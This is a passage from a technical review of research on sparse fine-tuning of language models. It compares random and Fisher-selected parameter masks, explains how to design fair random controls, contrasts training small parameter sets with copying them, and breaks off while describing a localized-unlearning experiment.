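Their first proposition is that only the part of $\Delta$ along the $r$ dominant directions noticeably affects the model's output. Their second is that a random set of more than $r$ parameters can, with high probability, approximately reproduce that part, and that the error shrinks as the set grows.

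We can again count equations and unknowns. Reproducing the step requires moving the right amount along each of $r$ directions, which gives $r$ equations, and each trainable parameter is an unknown. If every parameter affects every direction, which was not true in the ten-block problem, almost any set of more than $r$ parameters can reproduce the step.

To support the assumption that a few directions dominate, Adewuyi and colleagues saved the gradient at each of 150 training steps on Alphabet Sort and found that about 44 directions accounted for most of the variation. But 150 gradients can span at most 150 directions, even if more matter to the model. These gradients also depend on the rewards, because they are gradients of the training objective, whereas $F$ describes only the model's output probabilities. For the assumption that no direction depends on only a few parameters, they argue only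 that it is plausible, and they acknowledge that it is hard to verify.

The theory also does not predict where training fails. With $r=44$, the condition in the second proposition would put the limit near 44 parameters. The proof requires more, on the order of $r\log r$, which is about 170 multiplied by an unknown constant. Training failed at about 49,000 parameters in the smaller model.

The assumption of short steps may explain part of this difference. To have the same effect as a full update, an update to a fraction $p$ of the parameters must move each of them about $1/p$ times as far, which makes the whole step $1/\sqrt p$ times as long. The step is 10 times as long for a 1% mask and 100 times as long for a 0.01% mask, so an approximation that holds only for short steps is less reliable for sparser masks. This estimate is not in the paper, whose proofs assume short steps at every mask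 size.

The explanation may not need reinforcement learning. Xu and Zhang's random masks also worked in supervised fine-tuning, where the training answers come from elsewhere and nothing ties each step to the model's own output. Their linear model requires that no small group of parameters dominate, which is close to the assumption that no direction depends on a few parameters. The KL limit may help keep steps short, but the second proposition depends mostly on the directions being spread across parameters.

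### Comparisons with single layers and Fisher-selected masks

*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* tests only two alternatives to random masks, training the first layer alone and training the last layer alone. A random 1% mask beat both on every task. This is a weak test of whether selection helps, because layer position is a crude way to choose parameters and the comparison used a single random mask. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks were short. Adewuyi and colleagues expect larger models to tolerate masks at least as well, but think that harder tasks may need more trainable parameters. They also suspect that random masks cause more forgetting of other abilities, but did not test this.

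An earlier experiment, in *Beyond the Lottery Ticket* (Adewuyi, 2025), did include selected masks. Adewuyi tried to find the important parameters by their diagonal Fisher information, estimated from squared gradients on 1,024 examples, and used random masks as a baseline. On Alphabet Sort with the 0.5B instruction-tuned model, both kinds of 1% mask matched full fine-tuning, so Adewuyi saw no clear advantage in selection. The Fisher mask and the random masks had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.005, again the value expected by chance.

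However, their learning rates were very different. The Fisher mask used 0.000005, five times the rate for full fine-tuning, while the three random masks used 0.00005 or 0.0001, 50 or 100 times the full fine-tuning rate. By the step-size rule, this suggests that the Fisher-selected 1% held roughly a fifth of the summed gradient sizes, though Adewuyi did not measure this. If the important directions involved all parameters about equally, selecting by Fisher information would gain almost nothing. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, found that on a larger model and a harder task, Fisher-selected masks did much better than random masks of the same size.

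## Where selected masks beat random ones, and what makes the comparison fair

In their Fisher study, published in September 2026, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 8,513 mathematics problems. They used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. Each run made 1,000 updates, with four problems per update and eight answers per problem. The score is the percentage of correct answers on MATH-500, with four answers to each of the 500 problems.

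Before training, Zhang and colleagues had the model write one answer to each of 800 problems and used these answers to estimate every parameter's diagonal Fisher information. They ranked all the parameters in one list, made the top fraction trainable and kept that mask for the whole run. They also drew two random masks of the same size and ran every mask with the same four training seeds. The model scored 22.65% at the start and 56.41% after full fine-tuning.

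| Share of the model trainable | Fisher mask | Random masks (average of two) | Share of the full gain, Fisher | Share of the full gain, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 49.65 | 23.21 | 80% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 51.41 | 23.90 | 85% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 54.00 | 26.42 | 93% | 11% |
| 1% | 55.03 | 31.07 | 96% | 25% |
| 5% | 56.01 | 47.59 | 99% | 74% |

The two random masks scored within a point of each other at every size, so an unlucky draw probably doesn't explain their low scores.

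Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in on-policy distillation, where a model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that a stronger teacher model gives to them. They tested on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, with eight answers per problem. Accuracy was 16.25% before training. Random masks of 0.5% and 1% gave 15.05% and 15.73%, while Fisher masks of those sizes achieved 89% and 99% of the gain from full training. With 5% of the parameters trainable, the random masks reached 23.80% and the Fisher mask 26.25%, a gap of about six answers in 240.

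### Fisher information limits the gradient

Zhang and colleagues explain the advantage of Fisher masks with a short proof. For parameter $i$, let $h_i$ be the slope of the log-probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The parameter's Fisher information is the average of $h_i^2$ over answers that the model writes itself:

$$h_i=\frac{\partial \log \pi(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i},\qquad F_i=\mathbb E\left[h_i^2\right]$$

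In reinforcement learning, the expected gradient for this parameter is the average of $r\,h_i$, where $r$ is the reward. The probabilities of all possible answers always add up to one, so $h_i$ averages to zero on every prompt. Subtracting the prompt's mean reward $\bar r$ therefore changes nothing, and the gradient is $g_i=\mathbb E[(r-\bar r)\,h_i]$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes:

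$$|g_i|\le\sqrt{\mathbb E\left[(r-\bar r)^2\right]}\;\sqrt{F_i}$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, the first factor is at most 0.5, so a parameter with a Fisher information of 0.0001 has an expected gradient of at most 0.005, whichever answers the checker accepts. A parameter with high Fisher information may also have a small expected gradient, if its effect on the answers is unrelated to whether they are right.

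The same inequality holds for supervised fine-tuning, but its first factor is different and grows as the training answers become less likely under the model. If the model would almost never write such answers, the factor is so large that the limit is useless. Fisher information from the model's own answers should therefore be a better guide in reinforcement learning than in supervised training on unfamiliar text.

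To test the link, Zhang and colleagues estimated the gradient on 300 other problems. The 1% of parameters with the most Fisher information included 47.4% of the 1% with the largest gradients, while a random 1% would be expected to include 1% of them. The ranking was also fairly stable, with 73% to 77% of the initial top 1% still in the top 1% at each later checkpoint of full fine-tuning. This helps explain how a mask chosen once could work for 1,000 updates.

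They also asked why most parameters have so little Fisher information. At each position in an answer, a parameter's contribution is the variance of its effect on the scores of the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. In their example, "She drank a cup of", a parameter that raises the scores of "tea" and "coffee" equally does not change the choice between them. Parameters do tend to affect the scores of likely next tokens similarly. At the start of training, the contribution was 16% of what it would be if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely, and by the end it was 4%. This explains why Fisher information is generally low but, as they acknowledge, not which parameters have the most.

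### One learning rate for every mask

Zhang and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.0000005, for full fine-tuning, Fisher masks and random masks. Under the step-size rule from supervised fine-tuning, a random 1% mask needs a rate about 100 times higher than full fine-tuning, or 0.00005 here, and a random 0.1% mask needs about 0.0005. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* used rates 100 and 1,000 times higher for random masks of these sizes, and the masks roughly matched full fine-tuning, though on smaller models and mostly easier tasks.

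The random scores look much like those of runs that stopped too early. The following estimate is not in the paper. Suppose that a random mask learns at a fraction $p$ of the speed of full fine-tuning and would eventually reach the same score. Suppose too that full fine-tuning closes a constant proportion of its remaining gap at each update. After 1,000 updates, the mask has then made this share of the full gain:

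$$1-e^{-1000p/\tau}$$

With $\tau=37$, chosen to fit the 5% mask, the formula gives 24%, 13%, 3% and 1% for the 1%, 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.05% masks. The measured shares were 25%, 11%, 4% and 2%. If the formula is right, training with the random 1% mask achieved about as much as ten updates of the full model.

The fit is good, but a shortage of useful parameters would also make scores fall as the mask shrinks, so the fit does not settle the question. The estimate also implies that full fine-tuning made about three quarters of its gain in the first 50 updates, which could be checked against its scores at that point. The model's average Fisher information halved in the first 250 updates and changed little afterwards, which is at least compatible with such an early gain.

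If the estimate is right, selection made training faster without necessarily leading to better solutions. On the same curve, the Fisher 0.1% mask learned at about 7% of the speed of full fine-tuning, which is about 70 times as fast as a random mask of the same size. At a learning rate suited to full fine-tuning, that difference would be enough for the Fisher mask to succeed and the random mask to fail.

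Zhang and colleagues did not report a comparison with the learning rate tuned for each kind of mask, so nobody knows whether the random masks would have caught up. They present the masked runs as a test of their explanation for sparse updates, not as a new method, and they write that the subset that supports learning need not be unique. The result therefore shows that initial Fisher information identifies parameters that learn quickly at a low learning rate, but not that a random 1% of this model is unable to learn the task.

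The closest thing to a tuned comparison is the earlier experiment in *Beyond the Lottery Ticket*, which used learning rates 10 to 20 times higher for the random masks than for the Fisher mask. Both kinds of mask matched full fine-tuning. But the experiment covered only one short sorting task, on a model less than a third of the size, so it is weak evidence about competition mathematics.

### How unevenly Fisher information is spread

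The Fisher study also puts pressure on the theory behind the 20-mask experiment, which assumes that no important direction depends heavily on a few parameters. In that theory, no entry of an important direction is larger than $\mu/\sqrt D$, where $D$ is the number of parameters and $\mu$ is a modest constant. The assumption can be checked against the diagonal. A parameter's Fisher information is the sum of $\lambda_k v_{k,i}^2$ over all directions $k$, where $\lambda_k$ is the eigenvalue and $v_{k,i}$ is the parameter's entry in the direction. If every entry obeys the limit, then

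$$F_i\le\frac{\mu^2}{D}\sum_k\lambda_k=\mu^2\,\bar F$$

where $\bar F$ is the average Fisher information per parameter. No parameter could then have more than $\mu^2$ times the average.

We can estimate how far the real model is from this using Zhang and colleagues' measurements. At the start, the average per token was 22.19 millionths over all parameters, but only 4.48 millionths over the 99.95% with the least Fisher information. The remaining 0.05%, about 850,000 parameters, must therefore hold about 80% of the total. Their average is about 1,600 times the average for the whole model, so $\mu$ would have to be at least 40. The ranking and these averages came from different problems, so this result is not an artefact of ranking noisy estimates.

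This model and task differ from those in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, and a $\mu$ of 40 does not mean that random masks will fail. A random 1% mask of this model includes about 8,500 of those 850,000 parameters, give or take 90, and even a 0.05% mask includes about 425. If only ten parameters dominated, a random mask would usually miss them all, but it won't miss all 850,000. Still, the error of a random mask in the proof grows with $\mu^2$, so an uneven model needs more trainable parameters than an even one. This may partly explain why training in the 20-mask study failed at about 49,000 parameters, far above the minimum its theory suggested.

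An uneven spread also makes selection worthwhile. If gradients were spread evenly, a Fisher mask would have nothing to find.

### FISH Mask and its learning-rate search

*Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks* introduced this kind of selection in 2021 as FISH Mask. The method estimates each parameter's Fisher information, usually from 1,024 training examples, and trains the top-ranked parameters together with any new classifier. On GLUE with BERT-Large, a FISH mask covering 0.5% of the parameters averaged 82.6, compared with 82.5 for full fine-tuning and 76.8 for a random mask of the same size.

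The learning-rate search for both kinds of mask covered only 0.00001, 0.00005 and 0.0001, and 0.00005 worked best on most tasks. If that rate was also about right for full fine-tuning, the step-size rule would put the best rate for the random 0.5% mask near 0.01, a hundred times the highest rate searched. The search for BitFit, which trains only the bias terms (about 0.08% of BERT-Large), went up to 0.001, even though the random mask needed a high rate more than any other sparse method did.

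The scores by task also suggest that the random mask stopped learning too early. It trailed the FISH mask by 18 points on CoLA, 10 on RTE and 9 on MRPC, three small datasets on which seven epochs give few updates. Gemma's smallest random mask also did worst on these three tasks in the experiments of Rios and colleagues. On QNLI, SST-2, MNLI and QQP, which have far more examples, the random mask trailed the FISH mask by only one to three points. STS-B, a small dataset for rating how similar two sentences are, is an exception. The random mask scored 87.7 there, above both the FISH mask and full fine-tuning at 86.5.

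Selection may matter more when there is no pretrained model to start from. The same paper trained the image network ResNet-34 from scratch on CIFAR-10, letting the mask change every epoch. With 0.5% of the parameters trainable at a time, FISH masks reached 90.5% accuracy and random masks 74.8%. With 10% trainable, they reached 93.9% and 90.0%, and full training also reached 93.9%. The search covered five learning rates up to 0.4, so tuning is a less obvious objection here. These results are for changing masks, and a single 0.5% FISH mask kept throughout training reached only 78.5%.

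### GEM and the choice of layers

Selected masks do not always win. Kang, Kim and colleagues, in *GEM*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, compared three kinds of mask with 0.1% of the parameters trainable. One was random, one took the largest gradients, and the third was their own method. GEM scores each parameter by the size of its gradient relative to its weight:

$$\rho_i=\left|\frac{g_i}{w_i}\right|$$

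A gradient of 2 on a weight of 6 scores 0.33, and a gradient of 1.5 on a weight of 2.5 scores 0.6, so GEM ranks the second parameter higher although its gradient is smaller. GEM also divides the trainable parameters among layers in proportion to the overall size of each layer's scores multiplied by their entropy, a measure of how evenly the scores are spread. A layer with strong scores spread over many weights therefore receives more trainable parameters than a layer with a few isolated high scores.

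These are the averages over seven language tasks, with three seeds per score:

| Model | Full fine-tuning | Random mask | Largest gradients | GEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 67.23 | 66.29 | 64.37 | 68.85 |
| OPT-1.3B | 76.96 | 75.02 | 71.42 | 77.47 |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion) | 85.27 | 84.21 | 83.44 | 85.52 |

Random masks beat masks of the parameters with the largest gradients by 0.8 to 3.6 points on all three models, and GEM beat random masks by 1.3 to 2.6 points. So a large gradient at the start of training is not a reliable reason to train a parameter. Largest-gradient masks may do worse because the parameters they select are clustered. For a single token, a weight's gradient is the product of one input entry and one error signal at the output, so the largest gradients are concentrated in a few rows and columns. The resulting masks resemble the column masks that did worse than scattered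 ones in Xu and Zhang's experiments.

GEM's advantage seems to depend on how it divides parameters among layers. Kang and colleagues tested a version of GEM that kept the gradient-to-weight score but selected the same number of parameters in every layer, as their random masks did. On SST-2 and SQuAD with the three models, the scored masks did worse than the random masks in all six cases, by 0.7 to 4.0 points. Within a layer, then, selecting weights by score was no better than selecting them at random, and possibly worse.

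The ablation changes how many parameters each layer gets but always picks them by the same score, so it doesn't test whether that score picks better weights than random selection would. Randomly chosen weights might do as well as GEM, or better, if each layer got as many as GEM gives it. If they did, the method would have found useful layers rather than useful weights.

On school mathematics, GEM and the random mask scored close to each other and well below full fine-tuning. With Phi-2, GEM solved 48.78% of GSM8K, the random mask 47.96%, full fine-tuning 53.41% and LoRA 42.82%. GEM's lead over the random mask was larger on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, where GEM scored 43.58%, the random mask 40.18% and full fine-tuning 47.83%.

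*Fine-Tuning of Transformer models with Frames* (Adepu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains selected coefficients instead of selected weights. It writes the change to a matrix as $P_m C P_n^\top$, where the outer matrices are fixed and only scattered entries of $C$ are trainable. Choosing these entries at random worked well, and on GLUE it did better than choosing them by gradient. Each entry of $C$ changes many weights at once, so this is closer to a random subspace than to a random mask.

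### Which studies compare random masks with selected ones

Several of the best-known results about random masks include no selected mask at all.

| Study | What it compared random masks with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks* | Fisher masks, same narrow search of learning rates | Fisher masks better by 5.8 points on GLUE |
| *Beyond the Lottery Ticket* | A Fisher mask, with different learning rates | No clear difference |
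| Retault and Berreby | A mask of the entries that had grown largest in earlier rounds | Selected mask slightly better |
| Kowsher and colleagues | Slices of the most and least important weights | Almost no difference |
| Kang and colleagues | Masks of the largest gradients, and GEM | Random better than the first, worse than the second |
| Adepu and colleagues | Coefficients chosen by gradient | Random better |
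| Zhang and colleagues | Fisher masks, one learning rate for all | Fisher masks better by 8 to 28 points on MATH-500 |
| Xu and Zhang | Full fine-tuning, LoRA and other methods with few parameters, column masks | Random masks close to full fine-tuning |
| Rios and colleagues | Full fine-tuning, LoRA, classifier only | Close with Mistral, worse with the smallest Gemma masks |
| *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* | Full fine-tuning, first layer only, last layer only | Random 1% masks as good as full fine-tuning, better than single layers |

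The last three studies can show that random masks are enough for a task, but not whether selected masks would do better with the same number of parameters. Mukherjee and colleagues' retraining experiment tests a selected set of parameters but doesn't compare it with a random set.

### What a fair random control needs

A random control repeats the experiment on randomly drawn sets of the same size to show how well a set does without selection. Everything except the method of choosing the set should therefore be equal or, where equal settings would favour one side, equally well tuned. Five conditions matter most.

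1. The masks should have the same number of trainable parameters. If every run also trains a new classifier in full, a run with only the classifier trainable shows how much of the gain comes from the mask.
2. Each layer should have the same share of trainable parameters in both masks, or the researchers should say why not. To match a selected mask, count its parameters in each weight matrix and draw that many at random from the same matrix. Zhang and colleagues ranked the whole model in one list, so their Fisher masks could crowd into a few matrices while their random masks spread evenly. Running both an evenly spread control and a matched one would separate the value of choosing layers from the value of choosing weights within them.
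3. Each kind of mask needs its own search for a learning rate, and the best value should lie inside the range searched. The step-size rule gives a starting point. Divide the rate for full fine-tuning by the mask's share of the summed gradient sizes, which is about $p$ for a random mask and larger for a mask of large gradients. An equal rate can also hurt the selected mask, if it is a rate chosen for random masks.
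4. Both masks should train for the same number of steps, and the score should be recorded along the way. A random mask that is still improving at the last step has not shown its limit. Selection itself can cost training too. Retault and Berreby's selected mask came out of several rounds of training, and Mukherjee and colleagues' from a complete run.
5. There should be many random draws, each with its own mask.

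The learning-rate search in the third condition doesn't need to be repeated for every random mask, since random masks of the same size behave much alike. Trying six learning rates on three pilot masks takes 18 runs, and training 20 new masks at the best rate takes 20 more. The selected mask should get the same number of trial runs. Researchers should choose learning rates on validation problems and report scores on different problems.

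For Zhang and colleagues' 1% masks, such a search might run from 0.000005 to 0.0005, centred on the rule's 0.00005. Their design already meets several of the conditions, because the masks are exactly the same size and use the same training seeds, data rules and number of steps.

The number of draws limits how strong the statistical evidence can be. Suppose that a selected mask is really no better than a random one. Then the selected mask and $n$ random masks are $n+1$ masks of the same kind, and each is equally likely to score highest. If $b$ of the random masks score at least as well as the selected one, the chance of a rank that good or better is

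$$p_{\text{rank}}=\frac{b+1}{n+1}$$

Ranking a selected mask against random masks gives a p-value (unrelated to the trainable fraction $p$), which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if selection makes no difference. A selected mask that beats all of 20 random masks has a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048. If one random mask beats it, the p-value is 2/21, or about 0.095. With two random masks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/3, however large the gap. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random masks, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99.

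Training each mask with more seeds makes its score more precise but doesn't add random masks to the comparison. Zhang and colleagues use four seeds but only two random masks at each size. Their smaller random masks are also subsets of their larger ones, so the five sizes are not five independent tests.

Trying several selection scores and reporting the best one weakens the evidence that selection helps. If three selected masks are no better than 20 random ones, the best of the three still has a 3/23 chance, about 13%, of beating all 20.

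Rank tests guard against luck, but they don't correct for a handicap shared by every random mask. At a learning rate of 0.0000005, the Fisher mask beat two random masks that scored within a point of each other, so it would almost certainly have beaten 20 just as easily. That would lower the p-value from 1/3 to 1/21 without weakening the objection about the learning rate.

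## Training a small set of parameters compared with copying one

A small set of parameters can work well when trained, when copied, or both. Random sets often do well when trained and badly when copied, so a random control can rule out a localization claim in a training experiment but support it in a copying experiment. The claim that fine-tuned skills have a location comes from a copying experiment by Panigrahi and colleagues.

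### How the region is found

They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 13 classification tasks with 64 or 4,096 examples per class, mostly with plain stochastic gradient descent. For each task they take the 0.001% of parameters that moved furthest during fine-tuning as a starting set, $\gamma_{\text{base}}$, and then improve it:

$$\gamma=\gamma_{\text{base}}\odot(1-\sigma(S))+(1-\gamma_{\text{base}})\odot\sigma(S)$$

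$S$ holds one trainable score per parameter, and $\sigma$ maps each score to a number between 0 and 1. At first $\sigma(S)$ is close to zero, so $\gamma$ is the starting set. Raising a parameter's score removes that parameter from the set if it was in, and adds it if it was out. The search takes 100 gradient steps on $S$ to lower the copied model's loss on the task, while the pretrained and fine-tuned weights stay fixed. At small sizes, the learned region did much better than the starting set.

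With 4,096 examples per class, copying the region averaged 91.3 on six single-sentence tasks, against 92.0 for full fine-tuning, and 80.9 against 84.3 on six sentence-pair tasks. As with d90, the 95% that the copies keep is a share of the score, not of the improvement. On QNLI, where guessing gives about 50%, the copy scored 84.7 and full fine-tuning 88.0, so the copy kept about 91% of the improvement over guessing.

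The copied model also makes many of the same mistakes as the fine-tuned one. The two gave the same answer on 95% of test examples in the single-sentence tasks and 89% in the sentence-pair tasks. On QNLI they agreed 88.9% of the time, compared with the roughly 76% expected from their accuracies if their mistakes were unrelated.

Panigrahi and colleagues did test random regions of equal size, but only by copying them. They also copied the parameters with the most Fisher information in the pretrained model. These are the scores with 0.01% of the parameters:

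| Task | Full fine-tuning | Learned region, copied | Learned region, retrained | Highest Fisher, copied | Random, copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 92.2 | 90.8 | 77.8 |
| AG News | 92.7 | 91.1 | 91.2 | 80.3 | 65.8 |
| QNLI | 88.0 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 65.1 | 50.7 |
| QQP | 79.6 | 76.3 | 78.1 | 57.0 | 51.6 |

Copying a random set of parameters worked poorly, and making the set 100 times larger barely helped. With a random 1% of the parameters copied, the model still scored only 50.7 on QNLI and 78.7 on SST-2.

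For the retraining column, they trained only the learned region, starting from the pretrained model. This beat copying on three of the four tasks and was 0.2 points behind on SST-2. They take this as a sign that the region forms a trainable sub-network. But they don't report retraining a random region, so the experiment can't show that these 8,500 parameters train better than 8,500 random ones. Xu and Zhang's random masks of about 13,000 parameters came within two points of full fine-tuning on OPT-125m, so a random region might have done fairly well here too.

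### Copying and training a random set in a linear model

An invented example shows why random sets of parameters behave so differently when they are trained than when they are copied. Suppose a model's output is a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, all equal to 1. If fine-tuning raises every weight by 0.001, the output rises by 10.

Copying the final values of 100 randomly chosen weights, a fraction $p$ of 1%, into the pretrained model raises the output by only $100\times0.001=0.1$, which is 1% of the full effect. Training those 100 weights with the rest frozen can raise each by 0.1, which raises the output by 10. The trained weights make up for the frozen ones by moving 100 times as far as they did in the finished run, which copying values from that run cannot do.

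In general, if $\Delta h$ is the change that fine-tuning makes to an output, copying a random fraction $p$ of the update gives

$$h_{\text{copy}}\approx h_{\text{pre}}+p\,\Delta h$$

Accuracy does not follow this line, because a classifier changes its answer only when the output crosses a threshold. Suppose the model answers a question correctly when the output is above zero, and fine-tuning moves the output from −4 to +6. Copying 1% of the update gives −3.9, which is still wrong. The answer changes only when the copy includes more than 40% of the update. Small random copies should therefore barely improve accuracy, as Panigrahi and colleagues found. If the random 0.01% copies are about as accurate as the pretrained model, the random 1% copies achieved between 0% and 7% of the full gain on the four tasks.

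### Copying a random set and scaling it up

Under the linear estimate, a random 1% of the update has 1% of the effect, so multiplying those changes by 100 should restore the full effect. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu et al., 2023) calls this method DARE, for "drop and rescale". DARE resets a random share of the changed weights to their pretrained values and divides the remaining changes by the fraction kept.

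Resetting 90% of the update, and sometimes 99%, lowered scores only slightly on language-understanding, mathematics and programming tests when the remaining changes were enlarged to compensate. The largest models tolerated the most resetting. Without rescaling, resetting only 30% or 40% made results noticeably worse. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) explains that resetting some weights and enlarging the changes to the others have effects on the loss that cancel on average, so the loss stays about the same.

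A random set of parameters can pass a copying test if the experimenter can rescale the copied values. The model isn't trained after the copy, but rescaling moves the chosen weights the extra distance that training would have moved them, so their values no longer match those of the fine-tuned model. A copying test meant to locate a skill therefore has to use the unscaled values or rescale the random control as carefully as the selected set.

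Rescaling works only while the sampling noise is small. Let $c_j$ be the contribution of weight $j$ to an output. Keeping each contribution with probability $p$ and dividing it by $p$ gives the right total on average, with a variance of

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\sum_j c_j^2$$

If a layer has 768 inputs, as in BERT-base, and all contributions are equal, the typical error is 11% of the total at $p=10\%$ and 36% at $p=1\%$. These percentages are larger when positive and negative contributions partly cancel, because that shrinks the total without shrinking the error.

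Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DARE the Extreme*, prove a bound that grows in the same way, and they show that the method can fail. When they reset 99% of a BERT model's update and multiplied the rest by 100, the score fell from 90.25 to 51.00 on SST-2, about the level of guessing, and from 56.24 to 4.25 on CoLA. Smaller multipliers did much better. The best were about 30 for SST-2, which scored 85.64, and about 56 for CoLA, which scored 48.96. These copies had roughly 30% and 56% of the update's average effect, which was enough to keep most of the score while reducing the noise. Deng and colleagues also found that random copying worked better if they penalised large changes during fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues found a similar limit. Their fine-tuned weights had mostly moved by less than 0.002, and the method stopped working on models whose weights had moved by around 0.03 in further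 pretraining.

### Sets that train well and copy badly

A selected set can also work well when trained alone but poorly when copied. Panigrahi and colleagues found that training only the bias terms (BitFit) nearly matched full fine-tuning, scoring 87.8 against 88.0 on QNLI and 79.4 against 79.6 on QQP. Copying the biases from a fully fine-tuned model, however, gave poor results. Ordinary fine-tuning evidently does not rely on the biases, even though training them alone is enough to learn these tasks.

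High-Fisher parameters show a similar difference between training and copying. *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks* matched full fine-tuning of BERT-Large by training only the 0.5% of parameters with the highest Fisher information. When Panigrahi and colleagues copied high-Fisher sets in RoBERTa-base, they lost 23 points on QNLI with 0.01% of the parameters and 9 points with 1%. The comparison is loose because the sizes and models differ. The highest-Fisher sets also shared few positions with the learned regions. At 0.01%, the shared positions were 8% to 11% of those in either set.

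Whether a small copyable region exists depends on the optimiser. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW instead of gradient descent, they found no sparse region that worked well when copied. They did find such regions when they added a penalty on the total distance the parameters moved.

The size of Adam's steps probably explains this. Suppose that 0.01% of the parameters have gradients 100 times as large as the rest. With gradient descent, a parameter's contribution to lowering the loss grows with the square of its gradient, so these parameters account for about half of the reduction in loss. Adam moves all parameters by about the same distance, so they account for only about 1%. Both runs could learn the task equally well, but only the gradient-descent run would produce a tiny set of parameters worth copying.

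As an exception to this pattern, a model trained with AdamW on eight tasks at once had small copyable regions without any penalty. Panigrahi and colleagues speculate that learning several tasks together makes the model more likely to separate them.

### A reset experiment with an unclear design

Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, seem to offer a second random control for copying. They ask whether the running average of squared gradients that Adam already stores can replace diagonal Fisher information. They describe a test that fine-tunes BERT-Large, keeps the fine-tuned values of 50% of the weights and resets the rest to their pretrained values. The average score over nine GLUE test sets was 73.2 when the weights to keep were chosen at random, 82.4 when chosen by Fisher information and 82.3 when chosen by Adam's average.

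With a 50% mask, this result would fit the linear estimate, since a random half of the update should have about half its effect. But the caption of the results table gives the mask size as 0.5%. The experiment also follows the set-up of *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks*, which trains 0.5% of the parameters from the start and resets nothing.

The random mask's 84.4 on QNLI is too high for a random 0.5% copied without rescaling, which would probably have left the score near 50%, as it did for Panigrahi and colleagues. Either the mask kept half of the update, or the test trained 0.5% of the parameters instead of copying them. The second seems more likely, because the earlier training experiment gave similar averages (76.8 for random masks and 82.6 for Fisher masks) and CoLA was the random mask's lowest score in both experiments. Even if the mask did keep half of the update,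 the result is poor evidence about copying, because Li, Dangel and colleagues give no score for the pretrained weights alone, and without one we can't tell what share of the gain survived.

### What each test can locate

Copying a small set of parameters from a fine-tuned model can show where that run made its change, while training only those parameters can show where a change could be made. The two tests can give different models even for the same positions. Panigrahi and colleagues tested the region learned for QNLI on SNLI, a different set of inference questions. The copied model scored 80.1, the retrained one 66.4 and the fully fine-tuned one 62.1. Retraining had found a different solution in the same region, which did better on QNLI than the copy but worse elsewhere. The copied model also differed from the fully fine-tuned one, since it carried over to SNLI much better.

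The strongest evidence that copying finds something specific to a task comes from their eight-task model. They searched for a region for each task and found that the regions overlapped very little. Copying one task's region helped that task and a few similar ones, such as two sentiment datasets, but mostly didn't help the others. Regions for other tasks are a stricter control than random sets, because they came from the same search and also contain important changes to the model.

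Copying whole layers allows another control, which is to copy the same number of layers from other positions in the network. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) identifies a span of layers associated with reasoning and copies all its parameters from reasoning-trained models into matched instruction-tuned ones, without further training. In six sets of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, copies from other positions helped more the more they overlapped with that span. This is evidence that position in the network matters, but it doesn't show which weights within the span matter.

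Passing the copying test does not show that a region is unique. Panigrahi and colleagues' search uses the task's own training data, and choosing 8,500 positions out of 85 million can encode about 125,000 bits, so choosing the positions is a form of training. A random set is too weak a control because it is chosen without a search. A fairer control would run the same search inside a random tenth of the parameters. If that search also found a region that copied well, the learned region would be only one of several sufficient regions in the update. Panigrahi and colleagues report that searches with different training sets for the same task find heavily overlapping regions, which is some evidence against there being several. But in their single-task experiments, each search starts from the parameters that moved most, and those may be much the same from run to run, so some of the overlap could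 come from the starting set.

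## Unlearning with random and with correctly located parameters

Nobody knows in advance where fine-tuning puts a skill, so we can't check whether a search like that of Panigrahi and colleagues found the right parameters. Experiments on *unlearning* can avoid this problem. Unlearning means training a model to lose particular knowledge, such as someone's personal data, while keeping everything else. Ideally the model then behaves as if it had never seen the data, so researchers usually compare it with one retrained without that data. *Localized unlearning* changes only the parameters thought to hold the knowledge, in the hope of doing less damage elsewhere. To test whether location matters, researchers can plant facts in parameters they choose, then try to remove the facts by changing those parameters or others.

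### Facts planted in known value vectors

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, both instruction-tuned. They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, and planted the facts in the feed-forward layers. Such a layer computes

$$M(x)=\sum_i m_i(x)\,v_i$$

Here $m_i(x)$ is how active neuron $i$ is on input $x$, and $v_i$ is its *value vector*, the list of numbers that the neuron adds to the output in proportion to its activity. The experiment had three steps:

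1. Fine-tune the whole model on the 90% of the pairs it should keep. The resulting model never sees the other 400 pairs, so it is the target for unlearning.
2. Choose a random 10% of the value vectors and train only those on the 400 pairs. Whatever the model learns from these pairs is now in those vectors.
3. Unlearn the 400 pairs by training either exactly those vectors or a different random 10%.

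Lee and colleagues tried four unlearning objectives. WGA directly lowers the probability of the answers, with more weight on tokens to which the model gives high probability. NPO uses the answers as bad examples, and DPO also uses "I don't know" as a good one. RMU pushes the model's internal state on the questions to be forgotten towards a random direction.

Unlearning trades forgetting against damage, so a score at one arbitrary stopping point can mislead. Lee and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until the model had forgotten nearly everything, then blended its weights with the weights from before unlearning, in steps of 5%. This traces a curve of forgetting against retention. They measured both by extraction strength, which is high if the model can finish an answer after seeing only a little of it. The area under the curve is higher when the model forgets the 400 pairs and keeps the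 rest. These are the averages over five seeds:

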